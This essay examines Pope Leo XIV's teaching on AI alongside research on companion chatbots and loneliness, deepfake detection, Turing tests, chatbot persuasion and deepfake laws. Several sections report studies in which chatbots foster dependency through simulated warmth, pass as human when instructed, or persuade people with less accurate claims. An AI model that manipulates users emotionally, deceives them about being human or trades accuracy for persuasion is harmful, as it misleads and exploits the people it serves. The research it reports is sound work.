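The encyclical's claim about losing the desire to meet others is more precise than the message's claim about mirrors. In the message, people lose only the chance to meet others, so they still feel lonely and may go looking for company, whereas someone who has lost the desire feels no lack. The encyclical also goes beyond Leo's address of 22 May, in which he described the damage chatbots do by exploiting "our need for human relationships", because a company can exploit that need only while people still have it.

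### Three cases

If a virtual influencer's profile states that she is computer-made, nobody who reads it is mistaken about what she is. The deception argument then has little force, except that a follower may not know which company decides what she recommends. The replacement argument is also weak, because most followers would never have met a human influencer either. It becomes stronger if the company connects her account to a chatbot and she begins answering private messages affectionately at two in the morning, because she then occupies a place in the follower's life that a friend might have had. Her face is the same in both cases, so the objection must be to the private conversation.

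An animated character in a film also has a face that belongs to no one, and viewers cry when she dies, but nobody is deceiving them. She does not replace anyone either, because she never addresses viewers personally or changes her story to please them. They may even encounter a different mind in the film's author, which Leo values, and they can argue about the film with their friends. If an invented face were wrong in itself, Leo would have to condemn cartoons, and he plainly does not want to.

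The hardest case is a lonely person whom a chatbot helps. An eighty-year-old widower who can no longer leave his flat and has outlived his friends might talk every evening to a companion program. He knows it is software, so it doesn't deceive him. Whether it replaces anyone depends on what he would otherwise do. He loses a good deal if he would otherwise have had supper with his neighbour. But if he would have sat in silence, he loses nothing by talking to the program, and the help may be genuine on the encyclical's own terms.

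Leo's warning applies most strongly to this man because he has few real bonds, yet he also has the most to gain from a companion program. The encyclical does not resolve whether such a program would help or harm him. Argument alone could hardly do so, because the answer depends on how these programs affect lonely people over months and years.

### Experiments on loneliness

The largest recent experiment gives Leo some support. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked a random half of their French participants to hold at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The others carried on as usual. The study had 12,365 participants, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*.

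The people who talked to AI found the conversations pleasant, but by the end of the month they were lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed than the control group. They also ate more dinners alone and spent less time with friends and family in person. Fréget told Osmonbekov, as a guess, that a conversation with AI may sometimes prolong brooding and leave a person "slightly less inclined to go out", which is close to Leo's fear.

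The control group had no daily task, so the effect might come from thinking about one's personal life every day and have nothing to do with AI. The participants were also told to have these conversations, and people who seek out a chatbot may react differently.

A smaller Canadian trial included a comparison that helps with the first difficulty. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes how researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to three groups for two weeks. One group texted a fellow student they did not know, another chatted with a supportive AI "friend", and the third wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a person and by about 2% in each of the other groups, according to 404 Media. The chatbot therefore did no harm, but it helped no more than the journal. Unlike the widower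 in his flat, new students are unusually well placed to benefit from texting a stranger, because they may end up having lunch together.

Kirk and colleagues tested the effect of a chatbot's affectionate manner. In their main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted a language model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship, and randomly assigned one to each participant.

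At first people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Yet people became more attached as their enjoyment faded. Those with warm versions felt sadder when conversations ended and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, each by about 6 points. Warmth made no detectable difference to their mental health, loneliness or social ties.

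About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers regard as a sign of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people who use a warm version of the AI instead of a cold one, one more person shows this pattern.

These results call for a correction to Leo's message, which blames excessively affectionate chatbots. People became most attached to moderately warm chatbots, and the most affectionate version put them off. Kirk and colleagues calculate that the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that moderate level. A rule against extravagant declarations of love would therefore not cover the programs most likely to hold people's attention.

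Other trials are less discouraging. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned people to spend three weeks either chatting with Replika, a popular companion program, or playing word games. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the trial found no overall effect on the 183 participants' loneliness or relationships with other people. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika.

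The best evidence for a benefit comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), a series of studies in the *Journal of Consumer Research*. In one study, Knowledge at Wharton reports, 15 minutes with a friendly, empathetic chatbot eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person. Daily conversations over a week also eased loneliness. A chatbot that was helpful but showed no empathy had only a small effect, so most of the relief came from the simulated warmth.

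The two sets of results are compatible if a chatbot relieves loneliness briefly without curing it. This would fit with a year-long survey in four English-speaking countries, which found that lonely people turn to chatbots for company and that doing so may make them lonelier later, according to Hedrih (2026). However, surveys cannot easily show that chatbots cause the added loneliness, because people whose lives are getting worse may both feel lonelier and talk to chatbots more.

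The evidence for old people like the widower is limited. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pools three trials with 190 participants and finds no significant reduction in loneliness, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out either a large benefit or serious harm. Osmonbekov notes that a New York pilot programme with nearly 1,000 older adults did report a decline in loneliness.

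Leo's claim about losing the desire for human company goes further than any of these findings. People in the French experiment saw less of their friends, and people in the British one wanted more AI company, but neither result shows that anyone wanted human company less. A month is also a short time to lose such a basic desire. The encyclical's warning is a reasonable hypothesis with some early evidence in its favour, and it has more support than the opposite hypothesis, that companion programs will end loneliness.

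### The case for artificial friends

People can defend these relationships without claiming that a chatbot is a person. *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* describes research in which users of a social chatbot came to trust it more over time, told it more about themselves and felt that it knew them as individuals. Knowledge at Wharton quotes a participant in the loneliness studies who seemed unsure whether the chatbot counted as "someone" but still told the researchers how amazing it felt "to have someone (or something, I guess) listen".

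In the encyclical, Leo answers that simulated words build only the appearance of a relationship. A defender of chatbot companions can accept that and still ask why it should settle the matter. People get a great deal from attachments that nobody returns, such as to a novelist who died long before they were born. Doctors cannot prescribe friends, and some people have no other source of company left. Nancy Berlinger, a bioethicist, told Fortune that a chatbot will not replace the richness of human relationships, "but it's not nothing". Osmonbekov presents her view alongside the French results.

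This reply is persuasive for people who have no alternative, and Leo has come close to accepting it since May. It is weaker as a general defence, because a chatbot cannot give anyone the experience of being needed. Comforting a chatbot does not help anyone in the way the Canadian student helped a stranger by cheering them up, unless there is someone there to comfort.

### Is anyone there?

In paragraph 99 of the encyclical, Leo XIV says firmly that an AI system is not a person. He argues that AI systems have no body or experiences, feel neither joy nor pain, and do not know "from within" what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean. In his view, they have no conscience, because they do not judge good and evil or answer for consequences. They can simulate empathy and understanding but do not understand what they produce. Even their learning is only "statistical adaptation based on data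 and feedback", whereas people grow through choices, mistakes, forgiveness and fidelity.

A chatbot clearly has no human body, but the claims about inner life matter more to the argument and are much harder to check. In the paragraph before, Leo writes that even the designers of these systems have a limited understanding of them, and that their internal representations and computational processes remain "unknown". This raises the question of how he can be sure that the systems feel nothing.

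Leo has a partial answer. A chatbot trained on human writing would talk about feelings whether or not it had any, so what it says about itself is very poor evidence. But that leaves open whether it has feelings. Leo could add that a person, in his sense, is someone whom God has willed and called, and that no discovery about software could show this. A believer may find that sufficient, but it does not settle what can suffer, since Catholics accept that dogs feel pain without regarding them as persons.

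Popular opinion will not settle whether AI is conscious either. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, most participants did not believe that it is. A month with a warm version of the AI raised participants' belief in AI consciousness by about 5 points out of 100 compared with a month with a cold one. They were responding to its tone, since they had learned nothing new about how the systems work. This also weakens the case for disclosure, because a user can remember that she is talking to an AI while gradually changing her mind about what an AI is.

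If a companion program turned out to have experiences, Leo's replacement argument would need revising, because the user would be meeting someone after all. There would also be a new and worse objection, that a company was selling the affection of a being it had trained to please and that could not leave.

#### Rights and legal personhood

On 30 October 2026, Leo told AI experts at a meeting organised by the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican bioethics body, that machines are tools, not persons, and repeated the list from paragraph 99 (Leo XIV (2026), in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*). He also criticised proposals to give AI systems rights or legal personhood. In the English text quoted by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who was present, he warned that this "risks obscuring human responsibility" and could leave people who suffer harm "to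 confront a faceless entity" (Marcus (2026), in *Report from the Vatican*).

"Faceless" is a striking word, since a virtual influencer has a very attractive face. But that face belongs to no one who can be ashamed, apologise or pay compensation. Anyone ruined by its advice has to find the people who made the influencer.

This argument about responsibility is better than the one about inner life and does not depend on it. Companies have long been legal persons, though nobody supposes that they feel joy or pain, so denying that AI has feelings does not by itself rule out legal personhood. Legal personhood for AI should be judged by whether it helps injured people or lets manufacturers shift blame to their product. Dennett, who shared none of Leo's theology, came to a similar conclusion. In the passages that Daily Nous quotes, he wanted makers to be liable for any misuse of their products, and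 even "of the products of their products".

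## Can people still tell real faces and voices from artificial ones?

Leo XIV writes in the message that it is becoming "increasingly difficult to distinguish reality from fiction", or to know whether an account in a feed belongs to a person. He also calls chatbots "surprisingly effective at covert persuasion". Recent experiments support much of this. The evidence is clearest for cloned voices and short typed conversations, and least clear for still pictures of invented faces.

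In most of these experiments, people look at or listen to one item at a time and say whether it is real or artificial. Usually half the items are fake, so guessing gives a score of 50%. Someone who calls everything real also scores 50%, without catching any fakes. A more useful measure compares how often people call fake items fake with how often they call real items fake. If the two rates are the same, people cannot tell the difference.

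*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviews 30 studies of AI-made content, including written text. In 17 of them, with 2,285 participants in total, there was no clear evidence that people did better than chance. Accuracy in those 17 studies ranged from 28% to 67%, so an overall average is of little use.

### Still faces

In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (2026), Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues showed 40 faces, each for just under three seconds, to 172 adults aged 18 to 30. Half were photographs and half were images generated with Adobe Firefly. Participants judged 65.5% correctly. They leaned towards answering "real", although they knew some of the faces were artificial.

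Older fakes can be harder to spot than newer ones. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) showed each of 524 people faces from one of five generators, mixed with real photographs. People were right only about 57% of the time with StyleGAN2, from 2020, but between 75% and 82% of the time with GPT-5, released in August 2025. StyleGAN2 is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is trained to produce faces that a second network cannot distinguish from photographs. GPT-5 and other recent general-purpose programs can draw almost anything on request, but they tend to make people look too perfect. Guo and colleagues saw this look in more than half of the GPT-5 faces they inspected.

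Leo's claim that real and artificial are increasingly hard to tell apart does not hold for the invented faces in this experiment. That may not last, because developers can correct a glossy style. Guo and colleagues also used the pictures as the programs produced them, whereas a fraudster can generate fifty and keep the most convincing one.

Real and artificial pictures of well-known people seem to be harder to tell apart. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* found that people could not distinguish photographs of celebrities from versions made with ChatGPT. Participants saw the faces at a reasonable size and could not use mobile phones, so conditions were better than those in which many people look at pictures. This result matters more for deepfakes such as those of Leo, because their makers need to reproduce a particular person's face.

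### Video

The clearest evidence that fakes are getting harder to spot comes from video. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities. In each session, a volunteer judged 30 muted five-second clips, half of them fake. Volunteers caught 70% to 75% of the older fakes, which mostly altered a face in existing footage. They caught only 52.6% of the fakes whose whole scene was created by one of seven recent generators, including Kling 3.0 and Google's Veo 3.1.

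The subtitle of Shykula and colleagues' paper, *We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore*, overstates the result. Volunteers called 52.6% of the fake clips fake, which the paper describes as barely above chance, but they called only 24% of the genuine clips in the same collection fake. With equal numbers of each, they would be right about 64% of the time.

How well people can spot a fake video depends heavily on which program made it. When LTX 2.3 continued a video from a real opening frame, volunteers called the result fake 25.2% of the time, almost exactly as often as they called genuine footage fake. They caught about three-quarters of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0.

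*Synthetic Realities* (2026) reports a similar overall score. Its 87 participants judged historical footage, film and nature scenes and were right 60% of the time. They recognized 43% of the clips generated from a written description as artificial, but they also called 36% of the real footage artificial, so they could hardly tell the two apart. Clips animated from a still picture were the easiest to spot, at 79%, but such clips were among the hardest in the experiment by Shykula and colleagues, so it is too early to say which method fools people best.

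People were more accurate, at 76% overall, in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), a study of how viewers combine sight, sound and prior knowledge. They recognised 79% of real videos and 72% of deepfakes, but were equally confident in both kinds of judgment.

### Cloned voices

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 people with ElevenLabs, a service that costs as little as $5 a month. Three hundred listeners, hearing one clip at a time, correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. In January 2024, a magician had used the same service to fake a call in which President Biden told Democrats not to vote in the New Hampshire primary.

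Another 304 listeners compared two clips and said whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some voices might be artificial. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, they said it was the same person about 80% of the time. They rarely mistook two different people for one, even though Barrington and colleagues had paired similar voices.

*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) reports that fifty listeners judged 58% of ElevenLabs clones and 62% of real voices to be human, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had removed breaths and hesitations from all the recordings, which may have removed useful clues. Ivory and colleagues used the same clones in the other half of their experiment, and participants correctly identified only 54% of the voices, compared with 65.5%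 of the faces. Listeners' confidence did not predict whether they were right.

*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) tested a newer voice generator, Cartesia Sonic 3, by having 1,290 listeners compare recordings of 100 public figures. They judged a clone and a real recording to be the same speaker 59% of the time, only ten percentage points below the 69% for two real recordings of one speaker. The 59% is lower than the 80% that Barrington and colleagues measured, but this does not necessarily mean that people have become better at detecting clones, because these listeners often failed to match real recordings too.

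People do worse with simulated scam calls. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), listeners correctly judged whether the caller was human or AI 37.5% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

### Typed conversation

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge holds typed conversations with a person and a machine and then says which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran 1,023 five-minute games of this kind. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a particular kind of person, judges chose it over the real person 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they could not tell the difference.

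Without those instructions, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in only 36% of games. They picked ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, in 23%. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, the programs won by making humanlike mistakes rather than by displaying knowledge. The need for instructions offers little protection, because anyone running a bot to deceive people can write them.

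Longer conversations help judges somewhat. But in the published version of *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), judges still picked each of three current systems as the human at least 50% of the time. The figure for GPT-5 in 15-minute games was 59.3%, according to Particle News' *Study finds GPT‑4.5 can be mistaken for a human*.

Some researchers think such tests are too easy for the machine. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) followed Turing's own instructions more strictly, and only one participant mistook the program for a human. But the program was GPT-4, and its successor GPT-4o also rarely fooled Jones and Bergen's judges, who picked it as the human in 21% of games. The age of the model may therefore explain the result as much as the rules do. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a Finnish version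 in which judges reached the right verdict in 17 of 36 games and the wrong one in 16, although the researchers had expected the Finnish language and culture to give the machine away.

The person in Leo's example, scrolling through a feed, has a harder task than the judges in any of these tests. A judge in a Turing test knows that one of the two conversation partners is a machine and can question both. Students at San Diego did slightly better than people recruited online, possibly because they could ask about life on campus. Someone reading a stranger's two-line comment has none of these advantages and usually no reason to be suspicious.

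### Out-of-date fakes

Most of these experiments used programs that developers have since replaced. Lavan and colleagues collected their data in October 2024, and Ivory and colleagues used the same voice clones in a paper published in June 2026. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are also old models. The voice and conversation results therefore probably overstate how well people can spot fakes today. This is less certain for faces, because the older StyleGAN2 fooled more people than GPT-5 did. The video results are more current, since Shykula and colleagues used generators released between July 2025 and March 2026.

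Experiments also differ from ordinary life in ways unrelated to age. Warning people to look for fakes makes them more alert than they would be at home, but a muted five-second clip or a single sentence gives them less evidence than they often have. They also lack context, which may be the best clue. Outside an experiment, a man who gets a call in his daughter's voice asking for money can hang up and call her back.

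### Training and software

Guo and colleagues tried to teach people what to look for. One group watched a five-minute video on all five generators and answered ten practice questions. The other watched a video of one to three minutes on only the generator they would be tested on and answered five practice questions. The table shows accuracy on single images before and after the training.

| Generator | General training | Training on that generator |
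|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 (2020) | 56.5% to 67.6% | 58.0% to 68.4% |
| StyleGAN3 (2021) | 65.3% to 72.0% | 65.1% to 79.2% |
| GRAM-HD (2023) | 72.8% to 77.3% | 70.0% to 83.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | 88.0% to 81.2% | 89.4% to 97.4% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 75.1% to 75.7% | 82.0% to 93.9% |

Training people on the generator that made the pictures helped in every case, and the 342 participants who returned five months later were not significantly less accurate. General training had no effect on how well people judged GPT-5 pictures and made them worse at judging Stable Diffusion pictures, probably because they looked for faults that Stable Diffusion does not make. Outside a laboratory, people aren't told which generator made a picture, so general training is the kind they can get.

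Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) found in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* that people with exceptional skill at recognising faces were better than others at picking out GAN faces.

Teaching people to recognize fake voices seems harder. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to cloned speech but did not help them tell which voices were real. Barrington and colleagues suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking by asking open-ended questions. In a small follow-up with 30 listeners, typical accuracy was 57% for clips of someone reading aloud and 77% for unscripted speech. Their evidence comes from recordings, though, and a fraudster with a fast language model could make the clone answer such questions.

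Detection software also has trouble spotting fakes from new generators. Shykula and colleagues measured how often a program rated a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real clip; random guessing would score 50%. One detector scored 94% on older fakes and 50% on the new ones. The best of the nine detectors reached 70%. All nine had been trained on an older collection of altered faces. When the researchers retrained the best one on clips from a single new generator, its score rose above 93% for three commercial generators that were not in its training data, but training it on a different generator gave almost no benefit overall.

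People and software also make different mistakes. In *Is this real?*, people judged deepfake videos better than detection programs did. But in Shykula and colleagues' test, three detectors scored around 80% on the LTX clips that volunteers could not distinguish from genuine footage, so the software detected traces that people miss. Combining the two can therefore help. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026), a survey of this research, also reports that wrong advice from software leads people to wrong answers, and that simple tips help only slightly at best.

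### Persuasion

Leo says that chatbots persuade covertly, "through continuous optimization of personalized interaction". The largest test so far supports his claim that they persuade, but not that they do so covertly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models. The conversations changed participants' opinions, although the participants knew that they were talking to an AI.

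Tailoring the arguments to the individual made little difference in this experiment. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and the right instructions increased it by as much as 27%. The models were most persuasive when they packed their replies with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

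Salvi and colleagues (2025) did find that personal information helped, in a smaller experiment in which 900 people debated either a human or GPT-4. Nobody told them which, but about three-quarters of those who faced the AI guessed correctly. When GPT-4 was given basic facts about its opponents, such as their age and politics, it was more persuasive than a human in 64% of the debates that had a clear winner. Personalisation may matter in some settings, but Leo gives it more weight than the larger experiment justifies.

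Neither experiment shows that a chatbot must hide what it is to persuade people. But persuasion can still be covert if a user knows she is talking to a program but not that its owner set it up to change her mind about a tax.

### What suspicion costs

If people miss so many fakes, they might try to be more suspicious, but most of the clips they flag could then be real. Suppose 50 of 1,000 clips are fake, and viewers flag 70% of the fakes and 30% of the real clips. They would flag 35 fakes and 285 real clips, so only about 11% of the 320 flagged clips would be fake.

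In a laboratory where half the clips are fake, 70% of the clips these viewers flagged would be fake. They are no better at spotting fakes there, but genuine clips are much more common in the first case, so the viewers flag more of them by mistake. The invented rates are realistic. With the rates that Shykula and colleagues measured for the newest video fakes, about 10% of the clips flagged in the first case would be fake.

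If a campaign against deepfakes made the viewers warier, so that they flagged 90% of the fakes and 60% of the real clips, they would catch ten more fakes but wrongly reject another 285 real clips, one of which may be a woman's video of a policeman beating her brother.

Good fakes can make people doubt real recordings even without a disinformation campaign. Lavan and colleagues played the same 40 human voices to two groups. One group heard them mixed with fairly obvious synthetic voices and judged 81% of them to be human, while the other heard them mixed with convincing clones and judged only 62% to be human.

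A guilty person can take advantage of this doubt. A minister caught on tape asking for a bribe can now call the tape a deepfake instead of explaining what he said, without proving that anyone made one. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this advantage the "liar's dividend". It grows as the public learns about deepfakes, so a warning that helps people reject a false video of the Pope also makes the minister's excuse more believable.

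### Recordings and honest testimony

The philosopher Regina Rini has argued that the possibility of being recorded makes a great deal of testimony more reliable, even when no one checks it. This matters because people learn most of what they know about public life from what others tell them. A minister who describes a private meeting has a reason to be accurate if someone there may have recorded it, even if nobody did. If the public stopped trusting recordings, she would have less to fear from them, and her account would become less reliable even though no one had faked anything.

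On this view, Leo underestimates the problem when he treats it as one of telling reality from fiction, because even people who never watch videos rely on witnesses who have stayed honest for fear of being recorded.

Joshua Habgood-Coote, also a philosopher, has replied that fears of a collapse of knowledge are overstated. There are good reasons to agree with him. People learned from one another for thousands of years before anyone could record a voice, and forgers altered photographs long before AI. A recording has also never been enough, by itself, to establish the truth. The governor of Jakarta went to prison after the spread of a video that showed his real face and voice, with one word cut out. To judge it properly, people needed to know who had edited it and what the full speech contained, and they would need the same kind of information to judge a suspected deepfake.

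By this reasoning, courts and newspapers can keep using recordings because they can ask who made a file, compare it with other recordings and question the people who were present. If knowledge depends more on such checks than on how real a clip looks, viewers who score 60% in a laboratory won't necessarily believe whatever they see.

But the checks take time and money, and some recordings pass them more easily than others. A television company can vouch for its own footage and bring forward the camera operator as a witness. The woman who filmed the policeman may have only a copy on her phone, no other witness, and an opponent with a press office. Rini's worry applies most strongly to her, because a recording used to let an unknown person contradict a powerful one without relying on her word alone.

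## What does the message ask for, and does the law provide it?

Since people cannot reliably spot fakes for themselves, much depends on those who make, publish and regulate them. Leo XIV turns to these groups near the end of the message. He makes five requests that bear on faces and voices:

- Media companies should clearly mark content that AI has generated or altered, so that people can tell it from human work.
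- Developers should be open about the design principles and moderation systems behind their models, so that users can give informed consent.
- The heads of online platforms should look beyond profit to the common good, as they look after the well-being of their own children.
- National lawmakers and international regulators should protect people from emotional attachment to chatbots and curb false, manipulative or misleading content.
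- Everyone should learn to protect their own image, face and voice from use in fraud, cyberbullying and deepfakes.

Leo asks media companies for labels, but the anonymous YouTube channels that fake his sermons are not companies with professional values to appeal to. His last request leaves much of the work to possible victims, who can do little. For example, a girl who keeps her account private can still appear in the class photograph on her school's website. Leo does not ask lawmakers to ban deepfakes, to give people a right over their own likeness, or to make platforms take down a fake when its victim complains.

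### Truth and children in the encyclical

In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV calls truth a common good, which in Catholic teaching means something people share and nobody may keep for private advantage. He writes that truth is "not the property of those with power or influence". So viewers may have a complaint about a deepfake even when the person it shows does not. If a betting company pays a footballer to use his face in a fake "leaked" video, he has consented, but his fans have still been deceived.

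Leo says truthful information comes from checking sources, arguing responsibly and trusting one another, not from "centralized or automated control". He therefore gives governments no excuse to decide what is true. He asks lawmakers for more limited rules, which would protect personal data and make it clearer how platforms choose what people see. He also admits the Church has not always been honest about facts, and thanks the journalists who exposed abuse within it.

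He is more specific about children. He says that fake profiles and AI tools for altering images make grooming, blackmail and sexual exploitation more insidious. He wants age limits, specific protections against online sexual exploitation, and laws that hold service providers accountable "rather than shifting the whole burden of control onto families". This is a clear improvement on the message, whose only advice about deepfakes is that people should learn to protect themselves. Later in the encyclical he adds that people who design or finance systems that exploit human weakness are morally responsible for them.

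The Vatican conference of 21 May 2026 was about education in media and digital literacy. Leo XIV told the participants the next day that the Church must help to plan and carry out this education. He said that young people should learn "moderation and discipline" in using technology, a phrase from the 1963 decree that established World Communications Day. He asked nothing of lawmakers or companies in that speech.

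Two months later, European lawmakers relaxed a related duty. The EU's AI Act of 2024 had required companies that supply or use AI to ensure that their staff understood it well enough. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the Act so that companies need only take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. The lawmakers found the original duty too burdensome, particularly for small firms. Neither version covers schoolchildren or the older people whom Leo wants to reach, so teaching them falls to schools, parishes and families.

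### Four legal approaches

Lawmakers have tried to protect faces and voices by requiring disclosure, giving people a right over their likeness, having intimate images removed, and controlling digital replicas.

| Law or bill | What it covers | Who can act | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | AI-made images, sound, video and text; conversations with AI systems | Public authorities, which can fine companies | Purely personal use; a lighter duty for evident art, satire and fiction |
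| Danish copyright bill | Realistic digital imitations of anyone's appearance or voice | The person imitated | Satire, parody and criticism, unless they amount to seriously dangerous misinformation |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Intimate images of identifiable people, real or fabricated, published without consent | The person shown, who can demand removal; prosecutors and the Federal Trade Commission | For the criminal offence, police, legal and medical uses |
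| US NO FAKES Act (proposed) | Highly realistic computer-made replicas of a person's voice or appearance | The person, the heirs and some licensees, including record companies | News, documentaries, commentary, satire and parody |

#### Disclosure in the European Union

Article 50 of the AI Act requires makers of image, voice and video generators to ensure that everything the generators produce carries a machine-readable mark. It also requires businesses that publish a deepfake to tell viewers that it is fake. Chatbot makers must ensure that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious.

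These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). The one extension, which has now expired, gave generators already on the market by that date until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output (Ropes & Gray, *You Talkin to Me*). Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine for failing to mark at €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

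The Commission's guidelines define a deepfake broadly, as content that resembles an existing person, object, place or event and would falsely appear authentic. According to the European Outdoor Group's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers*, the final version extends this to "plausibly existing subjects". An advertisement in which a simulated doctor recommends vitamins may therefore need a label even if the doctor isn't based on a real person. This puts invented faces under the same rule as faces copied from real people, and Leo objects to both.

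Article 50 goes further than Leo's first request because it applies to many businesses besides the media. But it only requires them to disclose how the content was made. A company that publishes a humiliating fake video of a real woman complies with Article 50 if it labels the video correctly. The Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, such as a boy who fakes a video of a classmate.

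The law does less about emotional attachment. Under Article 50, a lonely user of a companion program need only be told that it is software. The AI Act also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or poverty to distort their behaviour in ways that cause significant harm, which might apply in an extreme case. A more direct California law, in effect since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. The reminder interrupts the conversation, but the chatbot may be as affectionate as before when the child returns.

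#### A right over one's likeness in Denmark

In June 2025 nine Danish parties agreed to amend the copyright act with two new protections, one for the general public and one for performing artists, according to the agreement published by the culture ministry (Kulturministeriet). The government first planned for the law to take effect on 31 March 2026, and then on 1 July. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, did not introduce the bill until 8 October 2026 and hoped it would take effect at the New Year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026).

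Under the draft that the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes, anyone who shares a realistic imitation of a person would need that person's consent, and the protection would last for 50 years after death. An imitation shared without consent would be illegal content, so the person imitated could report it to a platform under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on how platforms must handle such reports.

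The draft covered imitations of all people, including foreigners, so Leo could object to a deepfake of himself posted in Denmark. He would not have to show that it had deceived anyone or damaged his reputation. The separate rule for artists is narrower. It protects their performances, and *Copyright extension* (Teilmann-Lock, 2025) notes that it applies to citizens and residents of the European Economic Area.

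Of the four approaches, this one best fits Leo's complaint that deepfakes violate people "without their consent". It does not cover an invented face, since no real person can object. Nor does it cover a fake that its maker keeps private or a cloned voice used in a phone call to one person, because neither is available to the public. The caller is still guilty of fraud, but the person whose voice he copied has no claim under the new right.

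#### Intimate images in the United States and Europe

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-made images that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies.

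A victim does not have to hire a lawyer or prove who made the picture, which is a great practical advantage. But the Act covers only sexual images and videos, so it does not apply to a cloned voice alone or to fake sermons by Leo. Making such a video is also not an offence under the Act unless the maker publishes it or threatens to.

The EU regulates the tools instead. The amended AI Act bans AI systems intended to produce realistic intimate material of identifiable people without their consent. It also bans systems that can foreseeably be used to make such material and lack reasonable safeguards, such as refusing requests or filtering outputs. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. The Act exempts purely personal use, so the man who keeps his video to himself may still escape liability, but no company may lawfully sell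 him a program for making it.

In explaining the ban, the European Union lists the victims' "human dignity, personal autonomy, integrity and private life" among the things at risk, which is close to Leo's own vocabulary. The ban also requires less of victims than the American law, under which they have to find the image before they can ask for its removal.

#### Digital replicas in the United States

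Members of both houses of Congress introduced the current version of the NO FAKES Act in April 2025. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

The bill would give everyone a federal right to authorise or refuse realistic replicas of their voice or appearance. People could sue anyone who published unauthorised replicas or sold products designed mainly to make them. A platform that removed a replica promptly after a complaint would avoid liability. The right could last up to 70 years after death if the heirs kept renewing and using it.

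Such a law would most obviously benefit singers and actors, but it would also protect a shopkeeper whose voice is used in someone else's advertisement. The bill does not regulate how chatbots treat their users, so it would not stop a company from making a manipulative companion program with an original voice.

### Can a sacred face be for sale?

The Danish and American proposals both make legality depend on a person's consent, and someone who can consent can usually charge for it. According to Verfassungsblog's *Copyrighting Voice and Image* (2026), European law has traditionally protected a person's image and voice through personality rights, which are mainly defensive and cannot be transferred. Denmark would instead create an intellectual property right, which the article warns makes voices and images "potentially transferable and commercially exploitable".

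People can normally give up what they own, but they cannot give up their dignity. A woman who sells her bicycle cannot complain when the buyer repaints it. Kant distinguished things, which have a price and can be replaced by an equivalent, from persons, who have a dignity that admits no equivalent. A woman can let others do many things to her, but she cannot give away her standing to object when they treat her as a thing. In Catholic terms, she did not acquire that standing, so she cannot sell it.

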